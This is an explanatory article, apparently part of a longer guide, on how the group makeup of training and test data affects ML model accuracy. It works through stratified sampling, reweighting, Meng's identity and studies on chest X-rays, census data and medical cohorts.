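Researchers must also guess the standard deviations before they collect the data, and a bad guess can be worse than no guess. Suppose they swapped the two accuracies, expecting 80% in the larger group and 95% in the smaller one. They would draw only 57 records from the smaller group, and the overall margin would be 1.63 points, wider than under proportional allocation or even in a simple random sample. Neyman himself warned of this, and he considered proportional allocation the best general advice when a survey has many purposes or its purposes are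 not yet known.

He did adjust the sample sizes in a survey of Polish workers, because it seemed unreasonable to take the same percentage of districts from a stratum where 60% of people were workers as from one where 5% were. But he warned against leaving out the second stratum, because it might contain as many workers in total and their families might live quite differently.

### Dividing a dataset into training and test data

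Stratified sampling can also split an existing dataset. MIDRC, the US collection of medical images, releases about 80% of its data and keeps the rest hidden to test models on images their developers have never seen. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the collection divides each incoming batch. A program sorts new patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity. Within each combination, it randomly assigns about four patients in five to the open set and the rest to the hidden one. All images of a patient go to the same set, even if they arrive years apart.

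Baughan and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 patients by repeating the split 2,000 times. The hidden set's share of Black patients averaged 27.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, against 27.7% in the whole batch. If a fifth of the patients were drawn by simple random sampling instead, the standard deviation of that share would be about 1.3 points.

The method did no better than simple random splitting for the rarest groups, such as the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients. The six variables in the test define 9,072 possible strata, almost twice as many as there were patients. A stratum with one patient cannot be split 80:20, so the program in effect assigns that patient at random, with 80:20 odds. Each additional variable creates more of these tiny strata.

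The two sets also match each other rather than any outside population, so if hospitals send MIDRC too few images from some group, both sets will have too few. MIDRC therefore needs a second round of sampling to build a test set for a particular use. *Task-Based Sampling of Patient Data for Rigorous Machine Learning/AI Performance Assessment* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second round.

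### Importance weights and effective sample size

After data have been collected, researchers can correct group proportions with importance weights. A group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the dataset. If the target population is also the reference population, the weight is 1 divided by the PPR.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, give the example of a minority that makes up 10% of the training data, which come from academic medical centres, but 30% of the region where doctors will use the model. The minority's PPR is 10/30, or 0.33, so each of its records gets a weight of 3, and every other record gets a weight of 70/90, or 0.78. An error on a minority patient then adds three times as much to the training loss as it would without weights. The same weights can correct a benchmark score. If a model is right for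 80% of the minority and 95% of everyone else, its accuracy on a benchmark with the same mix as the training data is 93.5% without weights and 90.5% with them, which is the correct figure for the region.

Unequal weights have a cost, because the result depends heavily on a few records. Leslie Kish expressed this cost as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

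effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw² = n / (1 + CV²)

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 692. The formula is a rule of thumb because it assumes that the outcome varies equally in every group. For the equal allocation in the table above, the formula gives an effective sample size of 610, but the actual margin of 1.75 points matches that of a simple random sample of about 760.

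Weights of this kind don't make the results for a small group more precise. All its members have the same weight, so the group's estimated accuracy and margin of error don't change. Drawing more records from the group would narrow the margin. Weighting also can't correct for the absence of a kind of person from the data, which is a failure of covariate overlap.

### Partial reweighting

Since weights have a cost, the best weights for a small dataset may stop short of full correction. Asiaee and Aryan analyse a model trained on two groups. Let t be the minority's share of the target population, r its share of the training data and λ the total weight it has in training. Full correction means λ = t, and no correction means λ = r. They show that the model's expected excess error in the target population is at most:

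A(λ − t)² + B(λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of minority and majority records, while A and B are constants that depend on the data and the type of model. The first term is the penalty for training on the wrong mix, and full correction eliminates it. The second is the penalty for relying on few records, and it is smallest with no correction. The total is smallest in between, at:

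λ = (1 − γ)t + γr, where γ = B(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / (A + B(1/n₀ + 1/n₁))

As the dataset grows, γ approaches 0 and full correction becomes best. If there are few minority records, or nearly the same model suits both groups (which makes A small), γ is closer to 1 and the weights should hardly change. A and B are usually unknown, so Asiaee and Aryan try values of γ from 0 to 1 and keep the one that works best on held-out data weighted to match the target population.

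The first test used artificial data, with a minority that made up 10% of 2,000 training records and half of the target population. The best λ was about 0.30, halfway between the two shares. The average log loss, a measure of error for predicted probabilities, was 0.542 with partial weights, 0.551 with none and 0.556 with full weights. Full weights did worst, but all these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

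The gains on real data were also small. The Adult dataset contains US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When women made up 10% of the training data and half of the test data, accuracy was 83.1% with partial weights and 82.8% without weights. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, accuracy was 66.8% with partial weights and 65.2% without.

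The case for limiting weights is clearest when the minority group is very small. In another test on Adult, women made up 1% of 500 training records, so full correction gave half of the total weight to about five women. This reduced the effective sample size to about 20 by Kish's formula. Across runs, accuracy averaged 81.3% with full weights (standard deviation 2.2 points) and 82.3% with partial weights (0.5 points). But the unweighted model reached 82.1%, and with 200 records it slightly outperformed partial weighting. These results are stronger evidence against extreme weights than for partial ones.

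Asiaee and Aryan also argue that the wrong mix of training data can make fairness rules look better than they are. In one test, women made up 5% of 1,000 training records. A model required to give men and women positive predictions at nearly equal rates was 76.2% accurate, compared with 74.8% for an ordinary model, so the rule appeared to improve accuracy. A partially reweighted model without the rule reached 77.5%, which suggests that the rule had only made up for the shortage of women. The argument is plausible, but the 74.8% is hard to reconcile with the 82.3% that an ordinary model reached on the same dataset when trained on 1,000 records with even fewer women.

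The analysis assumes that the women in the training data are like the women in the target population, and likewise for the men. Asiaee and Aryan ensured this by discarding records at random from one dataset, but people who assemble real datasets have no such guarantee.

### Selection within groups

If the people selected from each group differ from the rest of the group, an estimate with perfect proportions has an error of:

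Σ W_h × (average of those selected from group h − true average of group h)

Reweighting changes W_h but not the difference in brackets. Suppose every record from the 10% group comes from one well-equipped hospital, where the model is right for 90% of that group, compared with 80% of the group overall. The group's benchmark accuracy will be 90%, and neither a PPR of 1 nor any group weight will reveal the error.

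Neyman made a related objection to the method of the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani. To choose which records from the 1921 census to preserve, they selected 29 of 214 districts so that the sample's averages for several known characteristics matched those of the whole country. Neyman showed that estimates from such a sample can be biased unless the quantity being estimated is linearly related to the characteristics used for matching. He plotted average income against the birth rate, one of those characteristics, and found that the relationship was far from linear.

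American pollsters used a similar kind of matching in the 1940s. The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) explains that if 30% of people live in cities of a million or more, 30% of interviews should take place there. In today's terms, the pollsters aimed for a PPR of 1 on each characteristic. Interviewers had quotas to fill but could choose whom to approach. In the 1948 presidential election, all three major polls used this method and predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* lists their figures for Truman as 45%, 44% and 38%, but he won with 50%.

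Quotas may not explain the whole error, because the pollsters had also stopped interviewing two weeks before the election. But CBS News reports that the pollsters then stopped letting interviewers choose respondents, and that their 1952 forecasts were more accurate. Many British pollsters still used quotas in 1992, when they wrongly predicted a Labour victory.

Researchers can make the same assumption when they plan medical datasets. *Adaptive Recruitment Resource Allocation to Improve Cohort Representativeness in Participatory Biomedical Datasets* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) simulated the recruitment of 10,000 people from nine US health systems. Repeatedly shifting effort between sites brought the volunteers' age, gender, race and ethnicity closer to census figures than equal effort at every site did. However, the simulated volunteers were drawn at random from each site's patients,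 adjusted at most for different response rates between demographic groups. The simulation therefore cannot show whether, say, the older women who volunteer are healthier than those who don't.

### Large samples and Meng's identity

A survey of COVID-19 vaccination shows how large the error can be even with stratified random sampling. In 2021, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook drew a stratified random sample of Facebook users every day, collected about 250,000 responses a week and weighted them by age, gender and other variables. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared the results with official counts of first doses. By May, this Delphi-Facebook survey overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points.

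Missing demographic weights explain part of the error. Adults with no education beyond high school, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 39% of the population but only 21% of the weighted sample. However, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high.

A much smaller survey by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per round, was only 4 points too high in May. Ipsos recruits people by post from a list of addresses and gives internet access to those who have none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of its March data using only age and gender, the result was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook at the same time, so recruitment mattered more than weighting. Being small did not in itself make a survey accurate, as two of three other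 small or medium-sized surveys also missed the official figure.

Xiao-Li Meng, one of the paper's authors, had published an identity in 2018 that explains why so many responses helped so little. For a population of N people and a dataset of n:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The error is the dataset's average minus the population's, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether they are in the dataset. In a simple random sample, ρ differs from 0 only by chance, typically by about 1/√N, which is about 0.00006 for the roughly 255 million adults in the United States.

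Suppose that vaccinated people are slightly more likely to respond, so that ρ is 0.01. With 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32. If half of all adults have had the vaccine, σ is 0.5, and the error is 0.01 × 32 × 0.5, or 16 percentage points. A simple random sample of ten people would have a typical error of the same size. Bradley and colleagues put Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size, adjusted for bias, at less than 10 in April 2021. Kish's formula does not capture this loss because it uses only the weights.

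Meng's identity extends to weighted data by replacing n with Kish's effective sample size and ρ with a correlation that accounts for the weights. Weighting therefore reduces the error only if it lowers the correlation enough to offset the smaller effective sample. Household Pulse's weights cut its effective sample size by a factor of about 4.6, so to reduce the error they had to bring the correlation to less than 47% of its unweighted value (1/√4.6).

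The identity holds for any average, including a model's accuracy on a benchmark. If the people for whom a model works well are slightly more likely to be in the data, the benchmark score will be too high. But calculating ρ requires the true average, which Bradley and colleagues had only because the government was counting vaccinations. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history from Statistics Canada, theoretical research after Neyman largely ignored errors from nonresponse and poor coverage.

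### Distorted relationships in All of Us

Selection can distort averages and also the relationships between variables that models learn from. The US research collection All of Us recruits volunteers, many of them through hospitals and clinics. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) draws a random sample designed to represent the US population. Among 249,121 All of Us participants, people who had had cancer died at 2.79 times the rate of those who had not (95% confidence interval 2.59 to 3.01). In NHANES, the ratio was 1.24 (1.16 to 1.33). Both figures are adjusted for age, sex and race or ethnicity, so differences in those characteristics don't explain the gap.

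One likely reason is that a medical centre recruits people currently in treatment, whereas NHANES also includes people who had cancer long ago. The people without cancer who join All of Us may also be unusually healthy. Some of the gap may come from measurement, though. All of Us takes both diagnoses and deaths from medical records, while NHANES takes diagnoses from participants' own reports and deaths from death certificates. The recorded death rate among people aged 80 and over was 17.5 per 1,000 a year in All of Us and 93.0 in NHANES, which suggests that many deaths are missing from the medical records.

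The link between income and mortality was nearly the same in both datasets, but 26 of 47 comparisons differed by more than 20%, and in five of those the relationship went in opposite directions.

The cancer figures also show that correcting group shares alone achieves little. Epidemiologists estimate the share of all deaths a disease accounts for from its hazard ratio and the share of people who have had it. For cancer, the estimate is 22.0% in All of Us and 2.3% in NHANES. These figures imply that about 16% of All of Us participants had had cancer, compared with about 10% of the US population. Reducing the share of All of Us participants who had had cancer to 10% would lower the estimate only to about 15%, because the hazard ratio would still be 2.79.

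## Does a model work better for a group that has a larger share of the training data?

Usually it does, at least when the group starts from a very small share. But the gains shrink as the share grows, and they often stop before the model works equally well for every group.

*Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the data clearly mattered. The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 and led to a widely used score for the risk of coronary heart disease. Nearly all of the original participants were white, and the score predicted risk inaccurately for other groups. When researchers later recalculated the weights of the same risk factors from more diverse data, the score predicted risk about equally well across racial groups.

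### Why more records should help

A model estimates patterns from examples, and an estimate from few examples is noisy. Suppose 30% of a group's members with a certain symptom have a disease. An estimate of that figure from 25 such people has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points from 100 people and 2.3 from 400. Halving the error takes four times as many people, so each additional person reduces it less than the one before.

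A larger share also gives a group more influence over a shared model. If different models would work best for different groups, training produces a compromise closer to the model that works best for the group with more records.

The precision of an estimate for a group depends on the group's number of records rather than its share of the data, so a larger share helps only if it brings more records. Experiments on group shares usually keep the total number of records fixed, so adding records for one group means removing records from another.

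### Bias, variance and noise

As Chen, Johansson and Sontag show in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), a model's errors for a group have three sources:

- Noise is the error of the best possible prediction from the available characteristics. If 70% of people with a given age, education and occupation earn a high salary, the best prediction for them is "high", and it is wrong 30% of the time.
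- Bias is the error of a model that is too simple for the pattern. A straight line fits a curved relationship badly however many records there are.
- Variance is the error that depends on which records happened to be in the training set. If one training set in five leads the model to predict "low" for the people in this example, its average error on them is 38% rather than 30%.

The gap between the error rates of groups 0 and 1 is then:

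gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

N, B and V are the average noise, bias and variance in each group. When predictions are scored as right or wrong, these averages include a correction, because random variation sometimes turns a wrong prediction into a right one.

More records reduce variance. Reducing bias takes a more flexible model, and reducing noise takes new variables, such as a more detailed job description. If the noise differs between groups, even the best possible model has a gap in error between them, and closing it requires either new variables or making predictions worse than they could be. Group differences in bias, variance and noise can also offset each other. If a small group has low noise but high variance, extra records will reduce its error but may widen the gap.

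Chen and colleagues applied this split to the Adult census data, in which about a third of the records come from women. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and its overall error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men, the larger group (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 15.4). However, it missed a larger share of high-earning women (44.8%) than of high-earning men (38.8%).

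They then increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen records, which left the share of women about the same. The gap in missed high earners shrank by 40%, and fitted curves suggested that it would level off at about 4 points with unlimited data. The curves also suggested that the gap in false positives (low earners whom the model labels as high earners) would stay at roughly 8 points. More data therefore reduced one disparity while the PPR stayed about the same.

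A difference in noise between the groups may explain the remaining gap. One method put the unavoidable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, but another put it at no more than 4.0% for men and 2.7% for women. These estimates can't both be right. Noise is hard to estimate when there are many variables, so we often can't tell how much of a gap more records could remove.

A gap in error rates sometimes points to missing variables. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available variables explain managers' pay better for men, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could help.

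In a second test, on the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, the size of an ethnic group did not determine how well the model predicted deaths. The model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for White patients. Its error rates for Hispanic and Black patients were also very different, although the two groups had similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%).

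In a third test, a model that predicted ratings from the text of book reviews had a mean squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Chen and colleagues concluded from this test that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

### A scaling law for group shares

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how the error for group g depends on the data:

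error ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of records from the group and n is the number from all groups. The n_g term is the error in what the model can learn only from the group's own records, such as the group's typical level of some outcome, and the n term is the error in what it can learn from anyone's records. The exponents p and q set how quickly these errors fall as records are added. If p is 1, doubling the group's records halves the n_g term, and if p is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many records. δ_g is the error left with unlimited data, which corresponds to noise and bias in the previous formula.

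If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction, σ_g is zero and the mix of groups doesn't matter. If developers train a separate model for each group, τ_g is zero and other groups' records don't help. Most models fall between these two cases.

Rolf and colleagues derived the mix that minimises average error across the whole population. If γ_g is a group's share of the population and p is the same for every group, the group's best share of the data is proportional to:

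(γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p + 1))

When p is 1 and σ_g is the same for every group, a group's best share of the data is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. A group that makes up 10% of the population should then supply 25% of the data, which is a PPR of 2.5. The table shows the n_g term for 1,000 records, with σ_g² set to 1.

| Small group's share of the data | Error term, small group | Error term, large group | Population average |
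|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (proportional balance) | 0.0100 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |
| 25% | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 |
| 50% (equal balance) | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

In this case proportional and equal balance give the same average error, and a mix between them gives a lower one. The small group has so few records under proportional balance that the benefit of adding more outweighs the slight loss for everyone else. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if σ_g and p are the same for all groups, any group of average size or smaller should have at least its population share of the data.

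Researchers tested how group shares affect error using five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, online course records and the Adult data. They kept the size of each training set fixed and varied the mix of two groups from all of one to all of the other. Average error changed little over a wide middle range, but rose sharply near the extremes in the two image datasets. For skin lesions, it rose when less than 20% of the images came from people aged 55 and over. Errors within each group changed much more than the average did, so developers could often reduce one group's error without raising the average much. Reweighting helped most when a group had a tiny share, but it increased the error on book reviews.

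The fitted exponent p varied widely. It was 0.47 for animals in the photographs, so doubling the number of animal pictures reduced the corresponding term by 28%. For women in the Adult data, p was 0.018, so doubling their records reduced the term by only about 1%.

These fits are unstable. The estimated remainder was 0.41 stars for reviews of history books and practically zero for fantasy books, but the fantasy estimate had a standard deviation of 0.72 stars. The exponent for fantasy was 0.02, so that term barely shrinks and looks almost the same as a constant. It is therefore impossible to tell from the data which part of the formula accounts for the error. Rolf and colleagues caution against relying on the individual estimates.

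The instability matters if developers use the law to plan data collection. Rolf and colleagues drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the law and calculated the mix that should give the lowest error for the worse-off genre. On average, this mix did better for that genre than proportional or equal balance, without increasing overall error. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

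Adding data can also make a model worse, although the law implies that it never does, whichever group the data come from. In a collection of skin images, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of harmless lesions. When Rolf and colleagues removed that study, the model's AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. Finally, the law does not account for labeling errors. If annotators systematically mislabel one group, a model trained on more records from that group learns the wrong pattern more precisely.

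### A theorem about closing the gap

Borza and colleagues asked what mix of records would make a model equally accurate for two groups. In their set-up, each person has a single score, and the person's label is positive if the score plus some random noise reaches a threshold. The threshold can differ between groups, and so can σ, the standard deviation of the noise. The model has to learn each group's threshold from that group's records. According to their theorem:

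expected gap = √(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

The expected gap is zero if n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁², meaning that each group's number of records is proportional to the variance of its label noise. If a group makes up 10% of the population and its noise has twice the standard deviation of the other group's, it needs four times as many records as the other group. That is 80% of the data, or a PPR of 8. With equal noise, it would need half of the data, or a PPR of 5.

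Population shares don't appear in the formula, so proportional balance closes the gap only by coincidence. For that to happen in this example, the small group's noise would have to be a third of the other group's. If the noise levels are different enough, no dataset of the planned size can contain the mix needed to close it.

The theorem is a useful reminder that difficult groups need more data, but its numbers depend on doubtful steps. Its largest omission is irreducible error, the mistakes that noisy labels cause even if the model uses the exact threshold. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution centred on the threshold with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 0.5 in the other. The best possible model is then wrong for 25% of the first group and 15% of the second. With unlimited data, the formula predicts no gap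 between the groups' error rates, but the true gap is 10 percentage points. Developers could close it only by withholding the easier group's records from training until that group's error rate rose to match the other's.

The formula also measures how far each learned threshold is from the true one, not the error rate. A slightly misplaced threshold changes predictions only for people close to it, for whom both labels are almost equally likely anyway, so the extra error grows with the square of the distance. If we redo the calculation using this extra error, and scores are equally common near both thresholds, the required ratio is σ₀/σ₁ rather than its square. The group in the example then needs 67% of the data instead of 80%.

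The proof uses the label noise in place of the spread of people's scores, although the set-up defines the two separately. It also assumes that the model applies a different threshold to each group and learns nothing about one group from the other. In their own experiments, Borza and colleagues removed the group attributes from the models' inputs. Under the split by Chen and colleagues, the theorem covers only a simplified form of variance.

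### Experiments on six datasets

Borza and colleagues used data on bar exams, loans, intensive care, government salaries in Texas, incomes in the US census and crime in US communities. For the four datasets that record locations, they built training sets of 2,000 records and varied a group's share across 200 levels from 0% to 100%. They trained logistic regression models and boosted decision trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). In a further test on the bar exam, census and crime data, they changed the share in steps of five percentage points and kept the training set the same size as the smallest group.

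When records in the intensive-care data were drawn at random from each group, a larger share of the training data raised the model's AUC for that group or at least did not lower it, as expected. But age was the only attribute for which any mix of groups produced equal AUCs. For sex and ethnicity, the model worked better for the same group at every share.

The result changed when the same shares came from choosing hospitals rather than individual patients. For sex and ethnicity, once a group's share of the training data exceeded its share of the test data, raising it further made the model worse for everyone, including that group. A likely reason is that finding more patients from one group means relying on the few hospitals that treat many of them. Those hospitals' patients may differ from other members of the group, and the dataset becomes less varied in every other respect. How developers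 reach a target share can therefore matter as much as the share itself.

In the Adult data, a group's share of the training data had little effect unless it was close to 0% or 100%. This fits the very small exponent that Rolf and colleagues found for women in the same data. Increasing the model's complexity helped more than changing the shares. Borza and colleagues varied the depth of the decision trees from 1 to 8 and the number of trees from 1 to 500. As complexity increased, the gap in true positive rates between men and women generally narrowed, whatever the share of women in the training data. Overall accuracy also tended to improve, although AUC fell moderately for the most complex models.

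Borza and colleagues present this test as a check on their theorem. However, a more complex model can reduce bias, which the theorem leaves out, but not label noise. The result is therefore better evidence that the simpler models could not capture the pattern for both sexes at once than it is for the theorem.

They also tried a program that repeatedly checked which group the model worked worse for and collected more records from that group. The program often over-sampled majority groups. This can happen because the larger group can also be harder to predict, as men are in the Adult data.

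### Men and women in chest X-rays

Chest X-rays provide the best-known evidence that a group's share matters, and some of the clearest evidence that balance may not be enough. For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in a collection of 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They set the share of women at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, kept the total number of images fixed, and gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits, and confirmed the main result with two other types of network and with CheXpert, another large collection.

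Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was also true. When a sex supplied 25% of the images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than when it supplied half. But a model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well for each sex as a model trained on that sex alone, with no significant difference between them.

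Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop to structural differences between male and female images. If they are right, a group's share of the training data should matter more the further apart the groups are in the model's internal representation of the images.

Larrazabal and colleagues compared the same sex under different training mixes. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, compared men with women under the same mix. They used the NIH and CheXpert collections, with 0%, 50% or 100% women in the training data and equal numbers of each sex in the test data. Because some patients had more than a hundred images, they kept only one per patient, choosing one that showed the disease where possible.

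In most cases, the model did not always work better for the sex with more training images, so unequal shares were not the only cause of the gap. For pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) in the NIH data, the model worked better for men at every share, even when all the training images came from women. In CheXpert, the pattern for the same disease was reversed.

These findings don't contradict those of Larrazabal and colleagues, because a group's results can improve as its share grows and still remain worse than another group's. Weng and colleagues also found that a group's share affected performance, strongly for some diseases, and they cite earlier work in which simple balancing was among the best ways to reduce gaps between groups in chest X-ray models.

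The remaining gap may exist because women's X-rays are harder to read. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes how breast tissue can hide parts of the lungs even from human radiologists. Weng and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the lower two-fifths of every image, which cut out the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. The reversal between the two collections would also be hard to explain by a difference in anatomy.

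They then trained pneumothorax models on equal numbers of men and women from each collection and tested them on images from the other. The large gap appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the model was trained on. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the test images or their labels rather than from the training mix.

Chest drains visible in the X-rays may be part of the reason. Doctors often use these tubes to treat a pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that in both collections, models were more likely to classify patients without a drain as healthy. They did worse on untreated patients with the disease and on patients who had a drain for another reason. If drains are more common among the male cases in a test set, the model will seem to work better for men, and more training images of women may not change that.

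### Equal numbers and equal exposure to error

The theorem by Borza and colleagues assumes that a shortage of records from a group harms only that group, which may not be true when groups share one model. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) analyses a linear model that serves two groups whose best predictors differ. The frontier is the set of models for which reducing either group's error, or the gap between the two errors, would increase at least one of the other two quantities. Developers choose a point on the frontier by deciding how much weight to give each group's errors, but a model trained on limited data will miss that point.

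If the estimated slope in a model with one input is wrong by 0.1, and no other error offsets it, the mean squared error rises by 0.01 times the average squared value of the input. If that average is 1 in one group and 4 in the other, the mean squared error rises by 0.01 in the first group and 0.04 in the second, regardless of which group supplied more training records. Extra records from either group help both groups by making the estimated slope more accurate.

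Fallah and colleagues conclude that equal numbers of records and equal exposure to estimation error are different goals. If developers already know how the inputs vary and correlate in each group, and the pattern is the same in both, the expected increase in error is equal even if one group has far fewer records. If the patterns differ, equal numbers of records don't make the increases equal. These expected increases are averages over many possible datasets. In any one dataset, a chance error in the model can reduce one group's error while increasing the other's, and the weighted average may hardly change.

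They also derived a rule for dividing a fixed number of records between the groups. If the inputs vary in the same way in both groups, the number of records from each should be proportional to the weight on its errors times the standard deviation of its outcome noise. This closely resembles Neyman allocation. The table compares the rule with the two earlier ones for a group that makes up 10% of the population. Rolf and colleagues' rule is calculated with p equal to 1 and σ_g² proportional to the noise variance, and Fallah and colleagues' rule is calculated with errors weighted by population share.

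| Goal and type of model | Best share with equal noise | Best share with twice the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Equal expected error in each group's own threshold (Borza and colleagues) | 50% | 80% |
| Lowest average error, with a part of the model specific to each group (Rolf and colleagues) | 25% | 40% |
| Lowest average error, with one shared linear model (Fallah and colleagues) | 10% | 18% |

Proportional balance is best in only one of these six cases, the shared model with equal noise, and only if developers know in advance how the inputs vary and correlate in each group. Estimating this from the same records adds another source of error, which grows with the difference between the groups' best predictors. When these predictors differ greatly, it becomes the main source of error, and the best mix moves towards equal balance, even if one group's errors count for much more than the other's.

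## Can one predict whether rebalancing will help a group?

Before paying for new records, a developer would like to know whether a larger share of the data will help a group. One way to predict this is to fit a scaling law, but that requires training many models, and the fitted laws are unstable. *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that takes less computation, which compares how an existing model processes the records of different groups.

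### How much a group's share matters

They used chest X-rays, images of skin lesions, online comments to be classified as toxic or not, and handwritten digits coloured red or green. For each dataset, they trained a model on a random part of the data and then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on new records. They divided the new records into two groups by one attribute at a time, such as the patient's sex or the angle of the X-ray. They varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping the total number of records fixed. As a control, they also divided the records at random.

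A straight line fitted to the results shows how much a group's accuracy changes as its share rises from 0% to 100%. The table gives this change in percentage points, averaged over the two groups. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases.

| Dataset | Attribute | Fine-tuning the whole model | Fine-tuning only the last layer |
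|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin lesions | Random split | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Random split | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Angle of view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Race (White or not) | −0.3 | −0.2 |

A random split cannot have a real effect, so changes of about a point in the skin and comment data are probably noise. The tiny effect of sex in the X-rays may not conflict with the finding by Larrazabal and colleagues that models trained only on men did worse on women, because the models that Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned had already learned from X-rays of both sexes. Even a group that made up 0% of the fine-tuning data was therefore not new to the model. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch,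 the effects on the loss were about ten times as large as when they fine-tuned only the last layer.

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for these differences: that a group gains more if it was scarce in the original training data, if the model was initially inaccurate for it, or if it has unequal numbers of positive and negative cases. No explanation held in all three real datasets, and scarcity did not significantly predict the gains in any of them. Poor initial accuracy correlated with larger gains in the X-rays (0.52) and the comments (0.93), so it has some use as a guide.

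In the comment dataset, the gains also correlated strongly with the balance of positive and negative cases. About 26% of comments that mention race or sexual orientation were toxic, compared with 10% or 11% of the rest. Raising the share of such comments also raises the share of toxic ones, so one cannot tell from this dataset which change affects the model.

### The latent separation hypothesis

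Alloula and colleagues propose that a group needs its own data when the model represents it differently from other groups. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer makes the prediction from that list. If X-rays of sick men and sick women produce similar lists, a last layer that works for men will also work for women. If the lists differ, the last layer has to learn about each group from that group's own records.

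In the handwritten-digit example, the model had to tell odd numbers from even ones. Colour is irrelevant to that task, and the model did about as well on green digits whether or not the new training data included any. But its accuracy on low digits (those below five) and on high digits fell sharply as each group's share fell, because a network cannot learn what an 8 looks like from a 4. The separation between low and high digits was about twice that between red and green ones, although all these groups had the same size, starting accuracy and mix of odd and even numbers.

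Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe the mechanism in terms of probabilities. For an image x and groups a:

P(disease | x) = Σ P(disease | x, a) × P(a | x)

A model can learn a separate rule for each group if the image reveals the patient's group, so that P(a | x) is close to 1 for one group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the model has to use one rule for everyone, and records from any group improve that rule.

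Jones and Glocker measured separability by training a second model to predict the group from the image. On the chest X-ray collection that Alloula and colleagues used, this model predicted sex with an AUC of 0.99 and race with an AUC of 0.95. But Alloula and colleagues found little separation by sex or race in the last layer of their own X-ray model. Both results can be true because a network trained to find fluid around the lungs can discard most of the information about sex in an image. Separation therefore depends on the model and the task as well as the images.

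### Total variation distance and the bound

Total variation distance measures the separation. To calculate it for two groups, we sort their values into the same bins, add up the absolute differences between the groups' shares in each bin, and halve the total. If three bins hold 50%, 30% and 20% of one group and 30%, 30% and 40% of the other, the distance is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Alloula and colleagues compare only people with the same outcome, such as sick men with sick women, so that a difference in disease rates doesn't count as separation.

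Suppose that this distance is at most ε and that two models share the same representation but have different last layers. Alloula and colleagues prove that:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

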